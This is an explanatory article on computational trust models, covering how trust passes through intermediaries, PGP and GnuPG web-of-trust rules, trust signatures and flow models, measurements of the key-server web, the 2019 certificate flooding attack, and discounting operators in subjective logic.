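# How trust passes through intermediaries: transitivity and discounting in computational trust models

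## What it means to trust someone through an intermediary

Computational trust models are formal rules for deciding how far one party should rely on another. They matter most when the two have never dealt with each other and the only evidence is what an intermediary says. Engineers have built such rules to decide whether a cryptographic key belongs to the person named on it, and whether a stranger on a file-sharing network will send a clean file.

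Alice's car has broken down and she doesn't know a mechanic. Her neighbour Bob, who gives good advice about garages, recommends Carol, who has repaired his car several times. Alice has never met Carol, so she has to judge how far to rely on Carol from what Bob says and what she knows of Bob. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) works through a version of this case and supplies much of the vocabulary. The trustor is the party who relies on another party, the trustee. Trust runs in one direction, from trustor to trustee, and it has a scope, so Alice may trust Bob about garages but not about investments.

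The field began in the early 1990s. In 1992 Phil Zimmermann's manual for PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program, described how users could vouch for one another's keys without a central authority. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, treated trust as something software agents could calculate with. By the early 2000s online markets and file-sharing networks needed ways to judge large numbers of strangers, and researchers built reputation systems such as EigenTrust (2003), which turn the experiences of a whole community into a score for each member. Jøsang distinguishes these from trust systems, which compute a score from one trustor's point of view and model the chains explicitly, whereas a reputation system shows everybody the same score for a given member and usually leaves chains out or handles them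 implicitly. He also complained that most designers started from scratch instead of building on each other's proposals, which is one reason the terms vary so much from paper to paper.

### Trust as a belief and trust as a decision

Most formal models treat trust as a belief about reliability, usually with a citation to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) gives his definition of trust as the subjective probability with which A expects B to perform an action that A's welfare depends on. For Alice, that is the probability that Carol will do the repair properly, as Alice judges it.

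Trust can also mean the decision to rely on someone. Jøsang illustrates the difference with an old, worn rope. A person would sensibly refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but would sensibly use it in a real fire if there were no other way out. The rope is no more reliable in the real fire, but refusing to use it is much more dangerous.

An example shows how the two notions are related. Suppose a good repair is worth 500 to Alice and a botched one costs her 300. If p is her probability that Carol will do the job well, hiring Carol pays on average when 500p is greater than 300(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.375. If the repair is to the brakes and botching it would cost Alice the equivalent of 20,000, the threshold rises to 20,000/20,500, or about 0.976. A belief of 0.72 in Carol's reliability is ample for the ordinary repair but far too low for the brakes.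 Even a favorable expected value may not be enough, because a trustor may find some kinds of damage intolerable however unlikely they are and however large the payoff. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, therefore include a limit on acceptable damage in their model. They also note that although trust varies by degree, the trustor must make a yes-or-no decision about whether to rely on someone.

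Gambetta's own wording ties trust more closely to the decision to cooperate than the definition that later modellers use. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote him as saying that calling people trustworthy implies a probability of helpful, or at least harmless, behaviour "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". The modellers keep the probability but drop the requirement that it be "high enough". This simplification is sensible for chains because Bob can pass on his belief about Carol, but not a decision that suits Alice, since he may not know that her problem is the brakes.

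Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a single probability. They concede that if trust were only a subjective probability, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the word adds nothing to ordinary talk of risk. In their own model, the degree of trust is the product of three confidences, which they assume are independent: that the trustee has the opportunity to act, has the ability, and will actually do it. Suppose two mechanics both have the opportunity. One scores 0.95 for ability and 0.6 for willingness, and the other has those scores reversed, so the degree of trust is 0.57 for both. Alice might deal with the skilled mechanic who cuts corners by insisting on a written guarantee, but a guarantee won't make the less able mechanic more skilled. If Bob reports only "0.57", she can't tell which of them she is getting.

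Marsh had similar doubts. In *Can We See It?*, a chapter of his textbook *Trust Systems* (2021), he recalls turning to numbers because he needed a form of trust that computers could use. He adds that trust isn't really probabilistic, since people in a trusting relationship don't toss a coin before each move. The philosopher Paul Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, separates trust from mere reliance altogether. One of his examples of trust is not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says the car needs a lot of work. Designers of formal models mostly accept that a number leaves out these aspects of trust, because they need something they can compute. The number is therefore best read as expected reliability, without the reasons behind it.

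### Referral trust and functional trust

If Bob recommends Carol to Alice as a mechanic, Alice relies on two kinds of trust. Her trust in Bob's recommendations is referral trust, and Bob's trust in Carol to repair cars well is functional trust. Bob doesn't need to be able to repair cars to deserve Alice's referral trust, but he must know who is good at it and say so honestly. Carol may be an excellent mechanic but a poor judge of other mechanics. If Bob trusts her in both respects, Jøsang counts that as two separate links.

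A trust chain is a path of referral links that ends in one functional link, and each link is a hop. Alice's chain to Carol has two hops, referral trust from Alice to Bob and functional trust from Bob to Carol, both based on direct experience. Alice derives functional trust in Carol from these hops, but it is indirect because she has never seen Carol's work.

Jøsang's criterion is that the last link in a chain must be functional trust and every earlier link must be referral trust. Suppose Alice knows Bob only as a good mechanic and has no idea whether he can judge anyone else's work. His praise of Carol then gives her very little reason to trust Carol's work. If Alice does trust Bob's recommendations, but Bob trusts Carol only as someone who knows all the garages in town, Alice has found another adviser but still has nobody to repair the car.

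A chain can have more than one intermediary. If Bob knows no mechanic, he may send Alice to his friend Dave, who may recommend Carol. Alice then trusts Bob to recommend somebody who can recommend a good mechanic, and the description gets longer with each extra person. Jøsang avoids these longer descriptions by treating referral trust as recursive. Every link in the chain has the same scope, "being a good car mechanic", and is either referral trust or functional trust within that scope.

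The scope of the final functional link also has to fall within the scope of every referral link before it. If Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Carol to fix his car, that gives Alice no basis for trusting Carol. Changing a wheel is part of being a good mechanic, so if Alice trusts Bob's advice on mechanics in general, the chain can support trust in Carol to change a wheel. But if Alice trusts his advice only on who can change a wheel, the chain can't support trust in Carol to rebuild an engine.

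A chain of trust can end in a statement instead of a person. Bob might tell Alice that the clutch is worn, rather than tell her about Carol. Jøsang and colleagues analyse such advice the same way, with Alice weighing Bob's claim by her trust in him on that subject.

### Transitivity, discounting and fusion

In logic, a relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Is taller than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" is not. If trust were strictly transitive, Alice would trust Carol whenever Alice trusted Bob and Bob trusted Carol, and the same would hold through a hundred intermediaries. Jøsang describes trust as only conditionally transitive, because the links must be compatible in kind and scope, and some philosophers and computer scientists think even this claim is too strong.

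The graded sense of transitivity is weaker and more useful. Suppose Alice's referral trust in Bob has strength r and Bob's functional trust in Carol has strength t, both between 0 and 1. A graded model uses a function f to calculate Alice's derived trust in Carol as f(r, t), which may be much lower than either r or t. Nearly all the differences between formal models of chains are in the choice of f.

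Discounting means weakening a received opinion according to how much the receiver trusts its source. If Alice trusts Bob completely, she adopts his opinion of Carol unchanged. If she doesn't trust him at all, then in the scheme that Jøsang and colleagues use, his opinion has no effect and she still knows nothing about Carol, which is different from believing that Carol is a bad mechanic. It is hard to distinguish "no information" from "bad" with a single number between 0 and 1, which is one reason opinions in subjective logic include a separate value for uncertainty.

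Fusion combines opinions from different chains. If Alice also asks a colleague, Erin, who has used Carol's garage, she has two chains to the same mechanic. She discounts Bob's opinion by her trust in Bob and Erin's by her trust in Erin, then fuses the results. Two favourable reports may reasonably leave her more confident than either would alone, provided that Bob and Erin aren't repeating the same story. Her overall confidence can therefore exceed the limit on what one chain can give her. She may also have grounds for confidence that don't depend on a chain. For example, if nearly every garage in town is good, she can be fairly confident in Carol without asking anybody.

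It is hard to say which discounting rule is correct, because there is little to test one against. Jøsang and colleagues call the lack of a benchmark a fundamental problem. They say passing trust along seems to be peculiar to humans and animals, with no counterpart in the physical world to measure. They also call the value of long chains debatable, though people do use them. Designers have chosen their rules largely by intuition about what should happen to trust as it is passed along.

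### Non-increase, per-hop decay and cut-offs

The most common of these intuitions is that trust weakens along a chain, which can refer to several different properties. Jøsang writes that trust should be "weakened or diluted through transitivity", and explains that this means Alice's derived trust can be at most as strong as the last recommender's trust in the mechanic. But derived trust that is exactly as strong as the last recommender's also meets this condition, even though it hasn't weakened.

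Non-increase means that derived trust never exceeds the strength of the weakest link in the chain. Per-hop decay means that every link with a strength below 1 makes derived trust strictly lower, unless derived trust is already zero. Per-hop decay is the stronger property, as long as a perfect hop (a link of strength 1) never raises trust. If links are removed one by one until only the weakest is left, derived trust rises or stays the same each time, so it can't have exceeded the weakest link in the full chain. A cut-off instead limits the length of the chain, which yields nothing beyond a fixed number of hops, however strong its links.

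A small example shows how the three differ. Alice's referral trust in Bob is 0.8, and Bob's functional trust in Carol is 0.9. A second version puts Dave between Bob and Carol, and a third adds a friend of Dave's between Dave and Carol. Every link after Alice's own has strength 0.9. Three simple rules, chosen only for illustration, give the following values for Alice's trust in Carol.

| Rule | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Non-increase | Per-hop decay | Cut-off |
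|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the weakest link | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes | no | no |
| Multiply the links | 0.72 | 0.648 | 0.583 | yes | yes | no |
| Take the last link's value for up to two hops, then nothing | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |

Under the weakest-link rule, adding Dave and his friend to the chain doesn't lower Alice's trust in Carol. It would stay at 0.8 through fifty such people, even though each one adds another chance of a mistake. Multiplication lowers trust with every link but never stops a chain outright, and when the links are strong, trust falls slowly: fifty links of 0.99 still leave about 0.61. The cut-off rule ends the chain at the third hop, but before that it can give too much trust. At two hops it gives Alice a trust of 0.9 in Carol, which is more than she trusts Bob, the only person vouching for Carol. A designer can combine these rules, for instance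 by multiplying the links and also refusing any chain of more than three hops.

The choice of rule can change what Alice does. Suppose that, given the stakes, she will hire a mechanic only if her trust is at least 0.75. Her trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Carol both meet that threshold, but multiplying them gives 0.72, so she keeps looking. Under the weakest-link rule she hires Carol, and would do so with any number of intermediaries like Dave between Bob and Carol. Under the cut-off rule she hires Carol if the recommendation comes directly from Bob but not if it comes through Dave, even though Bob trusts Dave exactly as much as he would have trusted Carol.

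## The PGP web of trust: thresholds, depth limits and flows

Phil Zimmermann had to choose a rule of this kind when he designed PGP, although his question was narrower than whether a mechanic does good work. PGP relies on public-key cryptography, in which each user has two linked keys, one public and one kept secret. Anyone can use Carol's public key to encrypt a message to her, but only her private key can decrypt it. She can also sign a document with her private key, and anyone with her public key can check the signature. Two strangers can therefore exchange private messages without first agreeing on a secret, provided each has the other's genuine public key.

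Getting the genuine key is the hard part. An impostor, Mallory, can create a pair of keys, attach Carol's name and email address to the public one, and upload it to a key server, a public directory of keys. If Alice encrypts a message with that key, Mallory can read it and Carol can't. Leiding and Dähn point out in *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) that nobody verifies the name and address when a user creates a key or when a key server accepts it.

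Web browsers deal with a similar problem through certification authorities, a small set of organisations that everybody trusts to vouch for keys. Zimmermann let every user vouch for keys instead. Once Bob has checked that a key is Carol's, he signs it with his private key, and the signature is his statement that the key belongs to the person named on it. The keys and the signatures between them form the web of trust.

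### Validity and introducer trust

PGP separates the validity of a key from introducer trust in its owner. Validity is Alice's confidence that the key belongs to the person named on it. Introducer trust is her confidence that the owner checks identities properly before signing other people's keys. Introducer trust is a form of referral trust, and validity is confidence in a statement at the end of a chain. Alice may be certain of Carol's key because they checked it face to face, but also know that Carol will sign anything. She may think Bob is very careful, but that doesn't help until she has his genuine key, because without it she can't tell his signatures from Mallory's.

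In the classic version of the rule, Alice gives each introducer one of three levels: complete trust, marginal trust or no trust. *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG*, by Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni, describes a key as valid if it is Alice's own, or if it is signed by at least C completely trusted introducers or at least M marginally trusted ones. An introducer's signature counts only if the introducer's own key is already valid, so the software starts from Alice's key and works outwards. PGP's defaults are C = 1 and M = 2. GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, uses C = 1 and M = 3.

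A more general formula combines the two kinds of signature. If a key has c signatures from completely trusted introducers and m from marginally trusted ones, its legitimacy is c/C + m/M. The key is valid if its legitimacy is at least 1, and marginally valid if it is between 0 and 1. With C = 1, this gives the same answers as the separate conditions. With C = 2 and M = 3, one complete and two marginal signatures give 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.17, so the key is valid even though it meets neither condition separately.

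A test script for GnuPG by Goutte-Gattat (2017), *trust-pgp-1.scm*, applies the classic rule to a small network. Alice has signed Bobby's key. Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank, and all three have signed Grace's. The settings change one at a time, and each change also applies to the rows below it.

| Alice's settings | Keys of Carol, David and Frank | Grace's key |
|---|---|---|
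| No introducer trust in anyone | unknown | not evaluated |
| Bobby completely trusted | valid | unknown |
| Carol and David marginally trusted | valid | marginally valid |
| Frank marginally trusted too | valid | valid |
| Maximum depth cut from 5 to 2 | valid | not evaluated |
| C raised from 1 to 2 | marginally valid | not evaluated |

Bobby's key stays valid throughout because Alice signed it herself. Grace's key becomes invalid when the maximum depth falls to 2, because it is three signatures away from Alice's.

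GnuPG's default maximum depth is five. David Shaw, who worked on GnuPG, defended having a limit in a 2005 mailing-list thread, *disjunct paths*. He argued that somebody one hop away is easy to judge, but further out "you just don't know the people any longer". Early versions of PGP had a maximum of four, according to the 1996 survey *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*.

The second row of the table shows why validity spreads through the web but trust does not. Bobby's signature makes Carol's key valid, but Carol's signature on Grace's key has no effect until Alice sets a level of trust for Carol by hand, whether or not Bobby trusts Carol as an introducer. A message on the GnuPG mailing list, *Documentation of trust model*, makes this point about a similar chain and adds that Alice doesn't know what Bob thinks of Carol, since an ordinary signature doesn't include that information.

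Under the classic rule, Alice therefore doesn't have to decide how far to rely on Bob's judgement of other introducers, because she must judge every introducer in the chain herself. Once she trusts them all completely, a chain of five signatures makes the last key exactly as valid as a single signature would. The chain's length matters only if it exceeds the limit. Judging every introducer is a lot of work for Alice, and Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, consider it infeasible for a user to judge everyone in the web. They think users can make reasonable assessments only over short paths through people they know.

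### Trust signatures and capped depth

Setting trust by hand is especially awkward in a large organisation where people come and go. PGP version 5 added trust signatures, which the Linux Foundation's guide to the web of trust describes as passing on trust in a person along with confidence in the key. *RFC 9580* (Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, July 2024), the current OpenPGP standard, defines a level and an amount for each trust signature. Level 0 is an ordinary signature. At level 1 the signer also vouches for the key's owner as an introducer. At level 2 the owner becomes a "meta introducer", who can name level 1 introducers. More generally, a level n signature lets the owner name introducers of level n − 1. The amount runs from 0 to 255. Values of 120 or more mean complete trust, and lower values mean partial trust, for which programs normally use 60.

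The levels bring back the nested descriptions that Jøsang's recursive form of referral trust avoids. If Alice gives Bob level 2, she trusts him to choose people who can vouch for keys, which is more than trusting him to vouch for keys himself. She can also use a pattern to limit this trust, for example to addresses at Bob's company.

Trust signatures make introducer trust transitive. If Alice gives Bob a level-2 signature and he gives Carol a level-1 signature, Carol becomes an introducer for Alice, even though Alice never set a level for her. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022), a draft specification of the rules in a newer program called Sequoia, gives an example in which people try to pass on more authority than they have. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each sign the next person's key at level 2 with amount 120, the last key being Ed's.

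| Signature | Level written | Level Alice accepts | What Alice concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice on Bob's key | 2 | 2 | Valid; Bob can name introducers |
| Bob on Carol's key | 2 | 1 | Valid; Carol can vouch for keys only |
| Carol on Dave's key | 2 | 0 | Valid; Dave is not an introducer |
| Dave on Ed's key | 2 | none | Not valid through this chain |

Alice accepts the smaller of the level written in the signature and one less than the level she accepted for the signer. She therefore accepts level 1 for Carol (the smaller of 2 and 1) and level 0 for Dave (the smaller of 2 and 0). Bob's signature on Carol's key specifies a higher level than Alice allows, but Walfield's rule lowers the level instead of discarding the signature, so Carol's key is still valid. If Alice had written level 3 in her signature on Bob's key, she would have accepted Ed's key too.

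This lets Alice set the maximum length of the chain. People further along can shorten it by writing lower levels, but they can't extend it past her limit. The cap doesn't limit how many people Bob may name or protect against the theft of his private key. In the Linux Foundation's example, set at the court of Louis XIII, D'Artagnan makes the King his meta introducer and can then verify nearly everybody at court, but an attacker who obtains the King's private key can infiltrate the whole court. Users who dislike this risk can tell GnuPG to use only the classic rule or never issue trust signatures, since delegation begins only when they trust-sign somebody's key themselves.

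### One network under three models

The classic rule, a probability model and Sequoia's flow model give different answers for the same network. In an example from Jonczy and colleagues, A wants to know whether K's key is valid. A has signed the keys of B and C. B has signed F's and G's, and C has signed G's. G has signed F's and K's, and F has signed K's. A trusts G completely, C and F marginally, and B not at all.

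Under the classic rule with PGP's defaults, the keys of B and C are valid because A signed them. G's key isn't valid, because it needs signatures from two marginally trusted introducers and has only one that counts, from C. A trusts G completely, but this doesn't help, because A can't be sure that the signatures under G's name are really G's. F's key isn't valid either, so K's key has no signature that counts.

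Jonczy and colleagues replace the three levels with the probability that each person is a reliable introducer, which is 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for F and 0.9 for G. They then treat the web as a network whose members fail independently, a standard problem in reliability engineering. The validity of K's key is the probability that at least one path from A to K runs entirely through reliable introducers. Only the paths through B and F, B and G, and C and G matter, because any other path just adds an unnecessary member to one of these.

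If G is reliable, which has probability 0.9, A needs only one of B and C to be reliable, with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.64. If G is unreliable, A needs both B and F, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total is (0.9 × 0.64) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.581. Adding the probabilities of the three paths would give 0.68, which is too high because it counts some cases more than once.

A must still decide whether 0.581 is high enough to accept K's key. Jonczy and colleagues built the model into a version of GnuPG with an adjustable threshold. K's key fails at the threshold of 0.6 they chose for their demonstration but would pass at their default of 0.5. Exact calculation can take exponentially long in a large network, so their program estimates the probability by random sampling.

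Sequoia treats the web of trust as a flow network, in which the amount on each signature is the capacity of a link. The value of a single path is the smallest capacity along it. The combined value of several paths is the maximum flow, the most that can pass from A to K without exceeding the capacity of any link. A total of 120 makes a key fully authenticated, and anything from 1 to 119 makes it partially authenticated.

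To put the same network in these terms, suppose A gives C a level-2 signature with amount 60 and gives B only an ordinary signature. C names G as an introducer with amount 120, and G signs K's key with amount 120. The path through C and G contributes 60. No other path adds to this, because B isn't an introducer and every other path runs through A's link to C. K's key therefore reaches half the required amount. Under the classic rule, C's support for G counts for nothing because it falls below the threshold at G.

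The same loss of information underlies Jonczy and colleagues' counterexample to the threshold rule. Suppose Alice has signed the keys of two completely trusted introducers, each of whom has signed the key of a different marginally trusted introducer, and both marginally trusted introducers have signed Bob's key. With M = 2, Bob's key is valid, because the completely trusted introducers' signatures make the marginally trusted introducers' keys valid, and two marginal signatures are enough. If each chain instead runs first through a marginally trusted introducer and then through a completely trusted one, each completely trusted introducer's key has only one marginal signature. None of those keys is valid, so Bob's key isn't either, however many such chains there are.

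In the other two models the order makes no difference. If complete trust is 0.9 and marginal trust is 0.5, each chain has a probability of 0.45, so two independent chains give Bob's key a validity of about 0.70 and three give it about 0.83. In the flow model each chain is worth 60, so two are enough for full authentication. This is a serious objection to the classic rule, because more evidence of the same quality should never leave Alice worse off. But the rule is quick to compute, and Alice can see exactly which signatures made a key valid.

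Depth limits still apply in the flow model and can rule out a route regardless of its amounts. In another of Walfield's examples, Alice gives Bob level 2 and amount 100. Bob has signed Ed's key directly with amount 30. A second route runs from Bob through Carol and Dave to Ed, and every signature on it after Alice's has amount 120. That route would be worth 100, but it requires Alice to give Bob level 3, so Ed's key gets only 30. If Alice raised Bob's level to 3, the total would be 100 rather than 130, because both routes share her link to Bob.

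### The case against reading amounts as probabilities

Walfield declines to treat a trust amount as a probability of correctness, partly because people reason badly about probabilities, so the numbers they enter may not mean much. The other reason is that a probability describes an introducer who makes occasional mistakes better than an adversary who makes none and lies when lying is useful. Mallory could sign 99 keys honestly, earn a rating of 0.99, and then sign a false key for the one person to whom Alice wants to send a secret. Although the rating would fairly summarize Mallory's record, it would be a poor guide to whether that signature was honest.

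Walfield reads the amount as a quantity of evidence, which makes it easier to ask how many people would have to conspire against Alice. If she gives several introducers level 1 and amount 60, a forger must win over at least two of them to get a false key fully authenticated, however reliable they have been in the past. Level 2 gives weaker protection. If Bob and Erin each have amount 60 and both name Dave as an introducer, Dave alone could supply the full 120.

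An important weakness of both the flow model and the probability model is that they assume introducers are independent. Walfield gives the example of Bob, who has an old key and a new one. Alice gives each key amount 60, intending to trust Bob partially, but any key he signs with both reaches 120. The probability model would likewise treat two keys rated 0.5 as two people and give 0.75. Two organisations that both verify owners by email are not independent either, because an attacker who can read the owner's email can deceive both. Walfield suggests that signers could record how they checked a key, so that software could limit how much any one method contributes.

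### The web of trust in use

Researchers can measure the web because signatures on key servers are public. Introducer trust is mostly private, so their figures give an upper limit on the keys users could verify. The usual measure is the largest strongly connected set, in which a path of signatures leads from every key to every other. It had 3,100 keys in 1996, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*. Guardiola, in *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks*, analysed data from July 2001, when the whole web had 191,548 members and 286,290 links.

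When Ulrich and colleagues took a snapshot of the key servers in December 2009, the servers held 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 were valid and had a signature to or from another key. About 45,000 keys, or 14% of that web, were in the largest strongly connected set, and the owners of the rest could verify little. Even in this set, the average distance between keys was about six signatures, one more than GnuPG allows by default. The best-connected key could reach 40,100 others within five signatures, which left almost 5,000 out of range. Most keys in the set had only one or two signatures, too few for GnuPG's rule of three marginal introducers, so other users could verify them only through someone they trusted completely.

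Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, studied large networks in which trust is the product of the link values along a path. Paths get longer as a sparse network grows, so if every link is below 1, average trust eventually falls to zero. It stays above zero only if enough links carry absolute trust, a value of exactly 1. In the simplest random network, the necessary share is one divided by the average number of links per member. The core of the PGP web averaged 7.58 signatures per key in November 2009, which would make the share about 13%. The problem is less severe in practice because path length grows slowly. Six links of 0.9 still give 0.53, and some trust survived in simulated networks of a million members with no links of absolute trust.

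Richters and Peixoto also found that the web was less decentralised than its design suggests. Two of the three keys with the most signatures belonged to organisations, the certificate issuer CAcert and the German computer magazine *c't*. Users who rely on such hubs have much less checking to do, but an attacker who deceives a hub can mislead all of them. Elsewhere, close-knit groups of users had signed one another's keys, which takes more effort but provides many alternative paths.

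Much of the information on the key servers was also out of date. Leiding and Dähn tested the 3.18 million unique email addresses in a snapshot from October 2014 and found about 40% unreachable. Existing trust measures excluded expired and revoked keys, but not keys whose owners no longer had the listed address. Such an owner can still sign files with the key, but Alice can't email him at that address.

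In a Sybil attack on the web of trust, Mallory invents a thousand people and has them all sign a false key in Bob's name. Ulrich and colleagues consider this unlikely to succeed against the classic rule, because Alice's software ignores those signatures unless she manually sets trust in the invented people.

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers did serious damage with worthless signatures by adding tens of thousands of them to the keys of two prominent OpenPGP contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Decipher reported in *openpgp certificate attack worries experts* that one key received nearly 150,000. GnuPG could stop working when it tried to import the flooded keys, though the signatures misled nobody about who owned them. Valsorda needed several attempts and more than ten minutes of processor time to import Gillmor's key, and GnuPG reported 54,614 signatures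 that it couldn't check. Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, expected that people with old installations would eventually import a flooded key and conclude that GnuPG was broken.

The cause was the openness that had let the web grow without a central authority. Gillmor (2023) notes in *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* that many key servers let any third party add a signature with any content to anybody's key. In July 2019 he had outlined a way to distribute other people's signatures safely. The method required several parties to act in a set order, and he wrote in a comment on the news site LWN that the real work would be building tools that ordinary people could use correctly.

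Some critics had given up on the web of trust before the flooding. Another comment in LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) quotes a report from nearly two years earlier, in which a developer calls the web "inherently broken" because only experts understand it, it reveals who has met whom, and it doesn't scale. He preferred trust on first use, which GnuPG already offered as an option. With this method, software accepts the first key it sees for a person and checks later ones against it. Debian, a large volunteer software project, kept the web of trust but put curators in charge of its collection of keys. Wolf and González Quiroga explain in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* that the fully decentralised version was not enough by itself for a project with such strict needs.

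OpenPGP still includes these mechanisms but has no standard rule for using them. *RFC 9580* defines the levels, amounts and scope patterns of trust signatures and leaves key management to the programs. The IETF's November 2025 draft, *OpenPGP Signatures and Signed Messages*, is still clarifying what particular kinds of signature mean. Two programs can therefore reach different results from the same signatures. If Alice partially trusts two introducers at amount 60 and both have signed Carol's key, Sequoia's rule fully authenticates the key, while GnuPG's default rule requires a signature from a third.

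## Discounting in subjective logic

In PGP, Alice might give an introducer, Bob, marginal trust because he has made mistakes or because she has hardly dealt with him, and her software treats the two cases alike. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang devised for reasoning from incomplete evidence, distinguishes between them. It also has several formulas for discounting, which differ in what Alice should conclude when she distrusts the person advising her.

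### Opinions and the evidence behind them

An opinion (b, d, u, a) concerns a statement such as "Carol will do a good repair". Belief b is the support for the statement, disbelief d is the support for its opposite, and uncertainty u is the lack of evidence for either. These three add up to 1. The base rate a is the statement's probability without any evidence about Carol herself, for example the share of good mechanics in the town.

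Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* (2006), calculate an opinion from past experience. If r experiences were good and s were bad, then:

- b = r/(r + s + 2)
- d = s/(r + s + 2)
- u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Suppose Bob has taken his car to Carol eight times and seven of the repairs were good. His opinion of her is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If he had never used her garage it would be (0, 0, 1), which is complete uncertainty. After eighty visits with seventy good repairs it would be about (0.85, 0.12, 0.02). Belief would still be seven times disbelief, but hardly any uncertainty would remain.

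The projected probability, P = b + a·u, turns an opinion into a single number. The base rate, a, is the share of the uncertainty that counts in Carol's favour. With a base rate of 0.5, Bob's opinion gives 0.7 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80. Beta distributions are a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and the projected probability equals the mean of the beta distribution with parameters r + 2a and s + 2(1 − a).

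The constant 2 works like two imaginary experiences, split between good and bad according to the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5 and no real experience, every probability of a good repair is equally likely. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, warns that a larger constant would make opinions insensitive to new observations. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, proved that four mild requirements determine everything in the mapping except the constant: belief and disbelief stand in the same ratio as the good and bad evidence; belief, disbelief and uncertainty sum to 1; no evidence means full uncertainty; and unlimited evidence means no uncertainty. They interpret the constant as a soft threshold for how much evidence a person needs before forming an opinion.

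A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2013) compares a fair coin with the question of whether there is life on a planet in a distant solar system. Somebody might put both probabilities at 0.5, but an opinion about the coin should have no uncertainty, while one about the planet should have a great deal. An analyst who must supply a plain probability may have to invent one for the calculation.

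### What distrust of an adviser means

To discount Bob's opinion of Carol, Alice needs an opinion of Bob as an adviser. Her opinion of Bob is (b₁, d₁, u₁, a₁), and Bob's opinion of Carol is (b₂, d₂, u₂, a₂). Jøsang and colleagues regard transitivity as a mental phenomenon with no objective version, so they offer three rules, called operators, for combining the two opinions. In the last row, P₁ is the projected probability of Alice's opinion of Bob, b₁ + a₁u₁.

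| Operator | Derived belief | Derived disbelief | Derived uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty favouring | b₁b₂ | b₁d₂ | d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂ |
| Opposite belief favouring | b₁b₂ + d₁d₂ | b₁d₂ + d₁b₂ | u₁ + (b₁ + d₁)u₂ |
| Base rate sensitive | P₁b₂ | P₁d₂ | 1 − P₁(b₂ + d₂) |

Under the uncertainty favouring operator, if Alice distrusts Bob, she thinks he doesn't know whether Carol is any good, so her disbelief in him becomes uncertainty about Carol. In the example from 2006, the adviser is rated (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the adviser's opinion is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The result is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is almost complete uncertainty.

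Swapping the two opinions changes the result. If Alice trusts Bob at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and he rates Carol at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), Alice's opinion of Carol is (0.08, 0.64, 0.28). Belief is 0.08 in both cases, but here someone Alice trusts has warned her about Carol, whereas before, someone whose judgement she doubts had praised Carol. Multiplying two plain probabilities would give the same result in either order.

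The opposite belief favouring operator assumes that a distrusted adviser consistently recommends the opposite of what he thinks. When the distrusted Bob praises Carol at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), Alice now gets (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), so his praise becomes a strong reason to avoid her. If he warns Alice against Carol, the warning counts in Carol's favour. Jøsang and colleagues compare this to the saying that your enemy's enemy is your friend, and they would use the operator only where the situation makes that plausible. They also doubt that it makes sense beyond two links, since the enemy of your enemy's enemy needn't be your enemy. The formula can still be applied to longer chains, and with complete distrust at every link, the conclusion about Carol reverses each time a link is added.

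To use this operator, Alice also needs evidence that Bob's advice is wrong more often than guesses would be. If half of his recommendations turn out badly, he may be guessing, and reversing his advice would give her only another guess.

The base rate sensitive operator is for cases where someone has no evidence about a particular adviser but has good reason to expect honest advice. Suppose a stranger arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person she meets for a good mechanic. He tells her that David is cheap but doesn't always do quality work, while Eric may cost a bit more but always does a perfect job. She has no evidence about this particular citizen, so her opinion of him is (0, 0, 1). The other two operators would leave her completely ignorant about which mechanic is better, despite the town's reputation for honesty.

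Discounting by P₁ lets her use what she knows about the town. Any disbelief in the adviser still turns into uncertainty about the mechanic, as under the uncertainty favouring operator, but part of her uncertainty about the adviser now counts as trust. If the base rate of honesty is 0.99 and the adviser is certain that Eric is good, her belief in Eric is 0.99 and her uncertainty is 0.01. Jøsang and colleagues warn that this can seem counterintuitive, because a highly certain belief rests on a highly uncertain one.

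They add that longer chains could make the problem worse. To extend the example, suppose the first citizen sends the stranger on to another citizen he has never met, and so on through fifty people, the last of whom is certain about Eric. If she works forward from her own end, her derived opinion of each new citizen is still (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of 0.99, so her belief in Eric is 0.99 however long the chain is. If she works backward from Eric, each citizen multiplies the belief by 0.99, leaving about 0.61. The uncertainty favouring operator gives the same answer in both directions. Jøsang and colleagues suggest limiting the base rate sensitive operator to the last link of referral trust. That would stop a chain of strangers from producing any belief, but only if she works backward.

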